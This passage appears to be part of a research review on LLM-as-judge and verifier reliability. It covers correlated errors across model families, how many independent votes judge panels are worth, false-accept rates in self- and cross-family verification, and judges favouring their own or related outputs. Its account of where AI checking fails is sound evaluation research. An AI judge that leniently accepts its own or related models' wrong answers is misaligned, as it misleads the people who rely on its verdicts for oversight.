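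When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice would give 33%. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random choice. These models are old now, but newer ones behave similarly on at least one specialized test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark with 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

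Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how agreement on wrong answers varies with the features of a pair:

| Feature of the pair | Added agreement on HELM | Added agreement on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| Same architecture | no data | 0.076 |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | 0.136 | 0.050 |

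On HELM, agreement between two models depends much more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts agreement of 0.60. The prediction rises to 0.62 if they come from the same company, and to 0.74 if both are instead one standard deviation more accurate.

The order is reversed on Hugging Face, where sharing a company and an architecture adds 0.142. One possible reason is that many entries there are adaptations of someone else's base model, so two models with the same architecture may also have the same starting weights. Even there, accuracy matters about as much among the best models, because its effect is larger when both models are accurate. In the regression, it adds about 0.145 for two models that are each two standard deviations above average.

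Models from different developers can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A user who paired them as proposer and verifier would have followed the usual advice but gained almost nothing.

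### When a model marks by its own answers

To see what shared mistakes do to a judge, Kim and colleagues simulated the simplest kind. The judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer as correct if the two match. They used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as the judge, and compared each model's judged accuracy with its true accuracy. The difference is

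inflation = share with the same wrong answer − share where only the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other model gets 60 right. Both are right on 58, and they give the same wrong answer to six of the eight that both get wrong. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it marks 64 of the model's answers correct. Six of those are among the model's 40 wrong answers, so the false-accept rate is 15%. If the model were closely related to the judge and gave the same wrong answer to all eight, the rate would be 20%.

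In the simulation, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated that of stronger ones. They often overestimated related models more than unrelated models of similar accuracy. But the judge's own accuracy limits how many wrong answers it accepts, because it can't accept more than it gives. In the example, even if the model repeats all of the judge's mistakes, the judge still rejects at least 30 of the model's 40 wrong answers.

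Most real judges read the whole response instead of only comparing final answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges of this kind on free-text answers from 39 models. The models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without the answer options, and the judges decided whether each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. The researchers used CAPA to measure how similar each judge was to each model, based on both models' answers to the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

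In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged more answers correct from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B (71%) than from Llama-3.1-70B (67%), even though the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

Across all models, the correlation between similarity to the judge and judge score averaged 0.84. Much of this is due to accuracy, since good models resemble capable judges and also deserve high scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge, so similarity is associated with 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores (the square of the correlation).

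This is good evidence that judges favour models that resemble them, whatever their family, but weaker evidence about false acceptance. CAPA also rises when two models get the same questions right, and a judge may be more likely to accept a correct answer if it would also answer correctly. Some of the extra score could therefore come from a higher true-accept rate. Goel and colleagues also note that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

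### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose steadily with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

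Errors in the answer key might explain some of the similarity between accurate models' mistakes. Suppose 2% of the keys to a set of four-option questions are wrong, and two models otherwise err independently. If each model finds the true answer 60% of the time, they will give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each finds it 90% of the time, they will give the same answer on 68%. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so most of the questions where both are marked wrong are ones with a faulty key, and on those both models usually give the true answer.

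*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four of the GPT and Claude models it compared got the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions wrong. GPT and Claude models were typically confident in the mistakes they shared. The paper lists flawed questions, shared misconceptions and shared biases from pretraining as possible causes, but the sample is too small to tell these apart.

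### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

A more direct kind of evidence comes from panels, in which several judges give verdicts on the same items. Here researchers compare the judges' mistakes as judges, and not their mistakes in answering questions. The usual measure is the correlation *φ* between two judges' error records, with 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one. (For models A and B above, *φ* is 0.375, the same as error consistency, because their accuracies are equal.)

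Averaging the votes of *k* independent judges reduces the random variation by a factor of *k*. Correlated judges reduce it by less. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, gives the number of independent votes that would do as well:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average *φ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

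9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The result was similar on two other sets of sentences. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

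All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a higher figure for its main panel. The panel's ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206 on RewardBench, which makes them worth 3.5 independent votes. But the ten judges were five small open models with two prompts each, and those models were right only about 63% of the time. Three current frontier models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent votes. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if their errors were independent.

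The effective number of votes measures redundancy, not accuracy. Hossain and colleagues got their highest figure on these pairs, 3.8 votes, by combining six frontier judges with the five open models. Yet a majority vote of that panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

A low correlation can also be misleading when one judge is much weaker than the other. Frontier and open judges had an average correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.44 among the frontier judges. At the average error rates of 11% for frontier judges and 34% for open judges, a correlation of 0.07 means that an open judge is also wrong on about 43% of the cases a frontier judge gets wrong. Another frontier judge is wrong on 54% of them. The correlation is much lower mainly because the open judge also makes many mistakes on cases the frontier judge gets right. For a verifier,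 the percentage of shared mistakes is more relevant than the correlation.

### Are the judges wrong, or the labels?

All of these correlations count any disagreement with the human label as an error. If the labelers followed a convention that the judges never saw, every judge will depart from it in the same direction, and their measured errors will be correlated even if their judgement is sound.

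*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found signs that different models make similar mistakes. It compared language-model judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. On six of the seven, Jev and the language models all gave lower ratings than people did. In a set of essays by language learners, people put 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while no judge in this comparison put more than about 4% there. The paper suggests that rating conventions missing from the judges' instructions might explain that gap.

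A general tendency to mark low doesn't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language-model judges on the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on the graded scales. The judges repeated Jev's answer in 96% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from how often they gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. Most of these errors were on items where the human raters disagreed with each other, so some of the 96% may reflect doubtful labels.

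Doubtful labels account for part of Kohli's result too. On the 51 sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and its value was among the lowest on RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on a vote among annotators. Labelling conventions probably inflate these correlations without being their main cause.

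The panel studies also report that voting barely helps. On Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The best model also beat a majority vote of 15 models on the Colombian law benchmark, by 90.5% to 84.3%.

These comparisons are hard on the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best until the labels are in. Qwen3-32B was the best on Kohli's main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two of the others. Someone choosing at random from the nine judges on the main test would have got an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel was worth 4.5 points to a user with no labels. A user with a few hundred labels could look for the best judge instead. (Reweighting the votes is another option, which a later section covers.)

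### How much does changing the family help?

The studies allow a direct comparison between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different ones:

| Study and test | Same developer | Different developers | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM, agreement when both wrong | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face, agreement when both wrong | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
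| Kohli, sentence pairs, error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench, error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety comparisons, error correlation | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0 |

(The first two rows are regression estimates for models of average accuracy. In the second, the models have different architectures, and sharing one as well would raise 0.46 to 0.54.)

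The last three rows are based on very few pairs from the same developer. Kohli had two, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and Hossain and colleagues had three, all among their Gemini models. The last two rows are therefore weak evidence that a shared developer makes no difference, and even weaker evidence that it makes errors less alike. The leaderboards have far more pairs, and they show that a shared developer adds some agreement.

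Even so, the first two columns are much closer to each other than either is to the value expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated. By Kohli's figures, two judges from the same family are worth 1.39 effective votes, and two from different families are worth 1.44. Kohli's panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 effective votes, slightly less than a typical panel of seven drawn from the same nine judges.

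Using a different model at all seems to matter more than using a different family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates of the same quantity had a correlation of 0.91 if the estimates came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more similar between models of the same family than between other models. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

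So using a verifier from a different model family does reduce shared mistakes, but only modestly, and the two models' mistakes remain far from independent.

Which other family a verifier comes from can matter more than whether it comes from a different family at all. In Kohli's panel, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.16 with those of Llama 4 Scout. Both are cross-family pairs, but the first correlation is higher than that of either same-family pair. However, these figures compare two judges on the same items. Finding out whether a verifier accepts more of its own family's wrong outputs requires experiments with actual proposers and verifiers.

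## Do verifiers accept more wrong answers from their own family?

Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question. They gave problems from nine benchmarks to 37 open models, had the models judge one another's answers, and concluded that cross-family verification usually helps most and self-verification least. (The machine-learning conference ICLR lists *Beyond Solving*, which also describes 37 models and nine benchmarks. It appears to be the same study under another title, not a replication.)

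### What Lu and colleagues found

The main analysis covers 21 post-trained models from four families: seven Qwen2.5, six Qwen3, four Llama 3 and four labeled DeepSeek in the study. For each verifier, Lu and colleagues averaged the results separately over its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families.

Calculating verifier gain takes only one round of verdicts. A test of whether it predicts real improvements used 12 of the smaller models and let each proposer try up to nine times, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. The measured improvements were noisy but followed the same pattern.

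Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be more accurate verifiers. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker solvers did, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from self-verification than weaker ones. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-verification, somewhat more from verification within their own family, and most from verification across families. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models benefited somewhat from checking themselves.

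Post-training for reasoning widened the difference. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 proposers by 8.2% on average and that of Qwen3 proposers by 35.4%. When the post-trained models judged their own answers, they had higher false-accept rates and smaller gains than the base models. When they judged other families' answers, their gains were larger, especially for Qwen3.

### How much of this is arithmetic?

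Verifier gain can't exceed one minus the proposer's accuracy. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, the gain is at most 0.10, whichever model verifies its answers. In self-verification, a strong verifier always has a strong proposer, so its maximum gain is small. When the same verifier judges other families, many of the proposers are weaker, so the maximum gain is larger.

Suppose three models show no favouritism, meaning that each has the same true-accept and false-accept rates on every proposer's answers, including its own. The other proposers are each right 60% of the time.

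| Model | Own accuracy | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Gain on own answers | Gain on others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The strong model gains more than three times as much from checking others' answers as from checking its own, although it judges both equally well. Only the gains from checking others' answers rise steadily with model strength. Lu and colleagues report this same pattern, so their results on gain are weak evidence of a family effect.

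Self-verification adds little to a strong proposer, but so would a verifier from another family with the same error rates. The effect of post-training on self-verification gains is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a large rise in a proposer's accuracy leaves much less to gain.

A fairer comparison would divide the true-accept rate by the false-accept rate. This ratio is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. In the table, it is 4.5 for the strong model on every model's answers.

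### Stronger proposers make more convincing mistakes

Stronger models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, and this finding is better evidence because the ceiling doesn't affect false-accept rates. But in self-verification, a stronger verifier is also a stronger proposer, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong proposers' mistakes are harder for almost any verifier to catch. False-accept rates could therefore rise with strength even if no model were especially bad at catching its own mistakes.

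In the cross-family results, the verifiers all judge nearly the same set of proposers, so better verifiers catch more errors. The same-family results fall in between. A Qwen3 verifier judges other Qwen3 models, which are mostly strong proposers.

Among the four DeepSeek models, larger verifiers accepted more wrong answers from the other three, which is harder to explain this way. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged the three larger ones, while the largest, with 32 billion, judged the three smaller ones. The largest verifier therefore judged the weakest proposers, which should have lowered its false-accept rate. Four models are too few to be conclusive, and larger DeepSeek models may just accept more wrong answers from any model, but we would expect a result like this if verifiers tended to accept mistakes they share with the proposer.

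Another difficulty is that a verifier's own wrong answers are all on problems it got wrong at least once, while another model's wrong answers include some on problems the verifier can solve, where it can compare the answer with its own. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers to problems it can solve and 60% of wrong answers to problems it can't, whichever model wrote them. If it can't solve any of the problems it got wrong, it accepts 60% of its own wrong answers. It accepts only 35% of another model's wrong answers if it can solve half of the problems that model got wrong.

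This is a reason not to rely on a model to check itself, but it doesn't justify changing families, because a more capable model from the same family can also solve some of the problems that the proposer can't.

Lu and colleagues also keep the verifier fixed and compare proposers, but a developer usually has a proposer already and wants to compare verifiers. That developer would do better to compare the false-accept rates of verifiers from the same family and from other families on each proposer's wrong answers. The study's grid of proposers and verifiers could be regrouped this way, although the verifiers would still differ in strength.

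### Many of the "different" families are related

Seventeen of the 21 models in the main analysis have Qwen ancestry, including the DeepSeek models, which are retrained Qwen models. A Qwen2.5 model that judges one of these DeepSeek models counts as a cross-family verifier.

If shared starting weights cause shared mistakes, some of the pairs counted as cross-family share mistakes too, and this confound makes the study understate the benefit of an unrelated verifier. Moving those pairs into the same-family group could therefore strengthen the result, though it would not correct for differences in proposer strength.

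Treating base and post-trained models as separate families affects only the results on post-training, because the main analysis has no base models. The "other families" for a post-trained Qwen3 verifier include the five Qwen3 base models, while those for a Qwen3 base verifier include the six post-trained Qwen3 models. The post-trained verifier therefore judges a somewhat weaker set of proposers, which may raise its gain a little. Each set has more than 30 proposers, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

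Lu and colleagues also compared models without relying on family labels, using sentence embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions were across all problems. The 12 models formed 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from proposers whose solutions resembled their own. Gain also fell significantly with similarity in the cross-family pairs, while gains in the same-family pairs were too small to show a strong relationship.

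Of the 108 pairs labelled cross-family above, 54 consist of two models with Qwen ancestry, but this matters less here because the analysis measures similarity directly. Proposer strength is a bigger concern. Two accurate models both write correct solutions to most problems, and correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike. Similar pairs may therefore contain stronger proposers, which make more convincing mistakes and leave less room for gain. The 132 pairs also come from only 12 models, so they provide much less evidence than 132 independent pairs would.

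A second measure of similarity, based on the probability a model assigns to the text, showed the same trend. Lu and colleagues prefer the embeddings because some text is easy for any model to predict. Neither measure controls for the proposer's accuracy.

### Why did an earlier study find that self-checking improves with scale?

*Mind the Gap* (2024) seems to contradict these results. It studied self-improvement, in which a model judges its own outputs, keeps the better ones or gives them more weight, and trains on the result. The improvement from this selection, called the generation-verification gap, grew with the computing power used in pretraining.

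The gap grew relative to the room left for improvement, but it didn't grow consistently in absolute terms. If selection raises a small model's accuracy from 40% to 52% and a large model's from 80% to 88%, the absolute gap falls from 12 points to 8, but the relative gap doubles from 20% to 40%. Similarly, the three impartial models above achieve 27%, 54% and 76% of the maximum gain from self-checking, although the strongest model has the smallest absolute gain.

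Lu and colleagues measure absolute gain, so much of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. *Mind the Gap* also found that, with the verifier fixed, the gap shrinks as the proposer gets stronger, which further supports the arithmetic explanation of the cross-family gains.

Lu and colleagues offer a different account. The earlier study used only base models from older families, and newer models often check their work while solving. Signs of this checking appeared in 73% to 96% of solutions from the newer families, compared with 1% to 2% from the older ones. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, a second check should find few more.

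This is plausible, and it would also explain higher false-accept rates on a model's own answers, because the errors left in a finished answer are the ones the earlier check missed. But a phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that the check corrected anything. A better test would be to run the same model with and without extended reasoning, then compare how well it catches errors in the two sets of answers.

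They also suggest that post-training makes a model's samples less varied. That would limit resampling, but it doesn't by itself lower the calculated gain, which depends only on the proposer's accuracy and the verifier's two error rates.

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that models remain better verifiers than solvers throughout self-training. Their theory holds that the gap between the two abilities drives improvement and shrinks exponentially towards a limit. However, they measure ability by a model's uncertainty about its responses, not by whether the responses are correct. Their "verifier" discards low-scoring responses and then picks the one with the lowest uncertainty per token, so the chosen response is likely to have lower uncertainty than a random one. Their result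 is therefore little evidence of whether a model can catch its own mistakes.

### Mathematics and factual recall

In the study by Lu and colleagues, gains were larger on grade-school arithmetic, AIME competition problems, Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions) than on other tasks, whichever family the verifier came from. A finished Sudoku is easy to check by looking for repeated digits. But the study's verifiers have to redo much of the work to check a matrix multiplication, and checking an answer about science or social studies usually takes the same knowledge as giving it.

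This difference appeared in self-, same-family and cross-family verification, so it doesn't depend on the definition of a family. The AIME result is less certain because the problems go back to 1983 and some models may have trained on similar ones.

*Mind the Gap* likewise found almost no benefit from self-verification on factual questions, and on Sudoku it found a benefit only for models with about 72 billion parameters. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that models can sometimes recognize facts they can't recall. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained models from four families on paraphrases of them. In every family, the models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answer.

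Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 using real facts that differ in how much people have written about them. Both abilities were poor for the least documented facts. With more documentation, recognition improved first, and the gap closed for well-documented facts. A verifier may therefore help with facts that appear only a few times in a model's training data.

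The researchers supplied the false statements in these tests, though, and a model may be less likely to reject a false answer that it produced itself. After further training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. Changing families might not fix this, because if several developers train on the same outdated pages, verifiers from all of them could accept an outdated answer.

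*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same problems, including on programming tasks. Such a verifier can still raise precision, as in the easy task in the first section.

### Comparisons that control for more

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, come closest to separating a model's failure to spot its own mistakes from general leniency. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Every model then judged the wrong answers from all six, with no label showing which model had written each answer. A statistical model accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each answering model's mistakes were.

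All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable wrong answers from other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a verifier accepted half of the comparable wrong answers, it would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

This is much stronger evidence than the trends in gain, because a strong proposer or a lenient verifier can't explain it. But it doesn't fully control for whether the verifier can answer the question. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the original error. The verifiers also saw only the image, the question and the proposed answer, so they had little writing style to recognize. The most likely explanation is that the models misread the image the same way each time.

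A different model that misreads the image in the same way would presumably accept the answer too. The study doesn't show whether models from the same family do this more often, because it estimates only the effect of a model judging its own errors. Two of the six models, Gemma-4-E4B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, come from Google, but one pair would be little evidence about families in general.

After models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptance without changing the model by having it look for a specific visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. The false-accept rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the proposed answer. Medical images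 may be an unusually hard case, since five models had false-accept rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general questions.

*PROVE* (2026) also used medical images, with GPT-5.4 as the cross-model verifier. The pooled AUROC was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked them. *PROVE* attributes this gain to shared failures in self-verification, but most of it could equally come from replacing weak verifiers with a strong one, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers while the other models scored 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs.

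*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, some code and some documents, with five planted errors in each. A fresh Claude session scored an F1 of 28.6%, and GPT-5.4's score did not differ significantly. Fresh-session Claude reviews scored higher on code, while cross-model reviews scored higher on documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

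Two review sessions with the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for two different models. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so Song cautions that the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models.

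Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because they may not be mistakes Claude would make. A model could be good at finding them and still overlook its own mistakes. The data have problems too. The same-model records contain no raw output, and Song excluded one set of self-reviews because its origin was uncertain.

Verifiers from different families can also differ in how often they wrongly accept or reject answers. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly check and repair their work. One method for estimating verifier errors underestimated the false-accept rate by 0.16 to 0.31 for all eight Qwen configurations. For Llama-3-8B, it estimated that rate well but underestimated the false-reject rate by about 0.53. Mistral-7B was very lenient, with a false-accept rate of about 0.71. Replacing a strict verifier with a Mistral model could erase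 any benefit from less similar mistakes, because the new verifier would accept so many wrong answers.

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* goes against the usual advice and proposes training one model to both write and verify answers. It attributes the disappointing results of external reward models to a mismatch between the answers they were trained to judge and those a specially trained proposer writes. A verifier trained on a proposer's kind of output can have an advantage in judging it, which may outweigh the harm from some shared mistakes.

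None of these studies compares same-family and cross-family false-accept rates on long agent traces. Lu and colleagues leave multi-turn problems to future work, and their results on single answers are weak evidence about traces, where an early mistake changes every later action.

### An experiment that would isolate family

The simplest useful design has a proposer and a different model as verifier from each of two families, A and B. Both proposers attempt the same problems, and both verifiers judge all the wrong answers without knowing their source. Suppose they accept these shares:

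| | Wrong answers by A's proposer | Wrong answers by B's proposer |
|---|---|---|
| A's verifier | 60% | 40% |
| B's verifier | 50% | 30% |

A study of A's verifier alone would find that it accepts 20 points more of its own family's mistakes. But B's verifier also accepts 20 points more of A's mistakes, so they are simply more convincing. A study of A's proposer alone would find that switching to B's verifier lowers the false-accept rate by 10 points. But B's verifier is equally stricter with its own family. The difference that remains after removing both effects is

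(60 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 0

so there is no family effect here. If B's verifier had accepted 40% of both sets, the result would be 20. Because two same-family pairs contribute to that figure, each verifier would be accepting 10 points more from its own family than its leniency and the proposers' persuasiveness predict.

The verifiers should still have similar accuracy on the problems. Doubling the odds of acceptance adds 17 points to a rate of 50% but 5 points to a rate of 90%, so a comparison between very different verifiers depends on whether we measure the difference in percentage points or odds. They should also have similar true-accept rates, since a verifier can lower its false-accept rate by rejecting more answers overall.

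To compare errors that are about equally hard to detect, researchers could take problems that both proposers got wrong, have verifiers from several other families judge the answers, and keep pairs of wrong answers to the same problem that those verifiers accept about equally often. A separate analysis should adjust for whether each verifier can solve the problem. If the family effect then disappears, it may be because related models lack the same knowledge. The main estimate shouldn't include this adjustment, because a developer would still want to know about the effect.

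With 400 wrong answers from each proposer, the 95% margin of error on the average family effect would be at most about 5 points if the answers were independent. The estimate would apply only to these four models. To learn about families in general, researchers would need many such sets of models, including several models from each developer, and should treat each set, not each answer, as one observation.

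Researchers could also test whether shared starting weights or shared later training matters more. DeepSeek trained both Qwen and Llama models on outputs from R1, so its Qwen models share starting weights with other models built on the same Qwen base, and later training with its Llama models. If verifiers accept more mistakes from models with the same starting weights, the developer's name is a poor guide to choosing a verifier. If the shared R1 training matters more, a verifier built on Llama could miss many of the same mistakes as a proposer built on Qwen.

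## Is the bias towards familiar outputs real, and what causes it?

A verifier might accept too much of its own family's work because it favours text that resembles its own, even if the two models make different mistakes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) make the best-known claim of this kind in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked models, including GPT-4, to compare summaries of news articles, and found that the better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

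But a good model may be right to prefer its own answers. If a judge writes the better answer 90% of the time and always recognizes the better one, it will choose its own answer 90% of the time without any bias.

### Earned and unearned votes

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's votes for itself into earned votes, where its answer is better, and unearned votes, where it isn't. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions. Its answer is better on 60 of them, and it votes for itself on 54 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40. It gives itself 70 votes but deserved only 60. The surplus of 10 is the 16 unearned votes minus the 6 votes it deserved but didn't give itself.

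Even the 16 unearned votes don't prove favouritism. The judge did worse on those 40 questions, so it may be unable to tell which answer is better. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's answers to the same questions with answers from another model that also did worse than the same opponent. If the judge votes for 14 of these, only two of its 16 unearned votes can be put down to its having written the answer, a difference of 5 percentage points over the 40 questions.

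They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and the results support this, although the abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% of self-preference remains after the control. The results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Measured self-preference falls by an average of 89.6% across the 50 that don't involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The remaining effect is statistically significant in 28 of the 54.

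The percentage makes the bias seem smaller than it is, because its starting total counts every vote for a judge's own worse answer as self-preference. Across those 50 combinations, judges voted for their own worse answers 39% of the time on average, and for other models' worse answers about 34% of the time. A judge guessing at random would do so 50% of the time in both cases. The average bias is therefore about 5 percentage points, an increase of about a seventh over the rate for other models' answers.

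The average also hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for others' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

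MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The last row is a repeat of part of the original experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, and GPT-4 now seems to favour other models' summaries. This reversal deserves some caution because the control summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and two summaries can both be worse than the control without being equally bad.

A similar problem affects the large positive differences. Among Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, the difference rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the largest. Larger models may favour their own answers more, but their wrong answers may also be more convincing than those of the weaker models that supply many of the controls.

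### Do judges favour their relatives?

Awuni and colleagues tested model families instead of single models, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 open-ended prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge compared answers it had written. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so an average answer had a support of 0.5.

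The natural way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks fair:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for other families | Difference in points | Other judges' support for it | Corrected lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +5.6 | 0.509 | +3.4 |
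| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +16.0 | 0.544 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +5.7 | 0.459 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.4 | 0.421 | +7.6 |

The comparison is misleading because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. Even a fair judge should therefore rate its own family's answers higher than the others if it is a Qwen model, and lower if it is a Yi model. Across the four families, the uncorrected difference correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

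The corrected lift keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, by comparing the support Yi's answers get from the Yi judge with the support they get from the other three judges. It is positive for all four families and averages 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. (The uncorrected differences have the same average, so the error changes which families look biased without changing the overall effect.)

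Quality differences that the panel missed don't seem to explain the family effect. Two people compared some of the answers without knowing which models had written them, and controlling for the verdicts they agreed on left the effect about the same. But they agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so this is a weak control.

The lift may be larger among judges whose choices don't depend on the order of the two answers. Judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed, and the study counted those pairs as ties.

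This study measures which of two answers a judge prefers, not whether the judge accepts a wrong one. It has no answer key and leaves out mathematics and code, so a 6.7-point increase can't be converted into a change in the false-accept rate.

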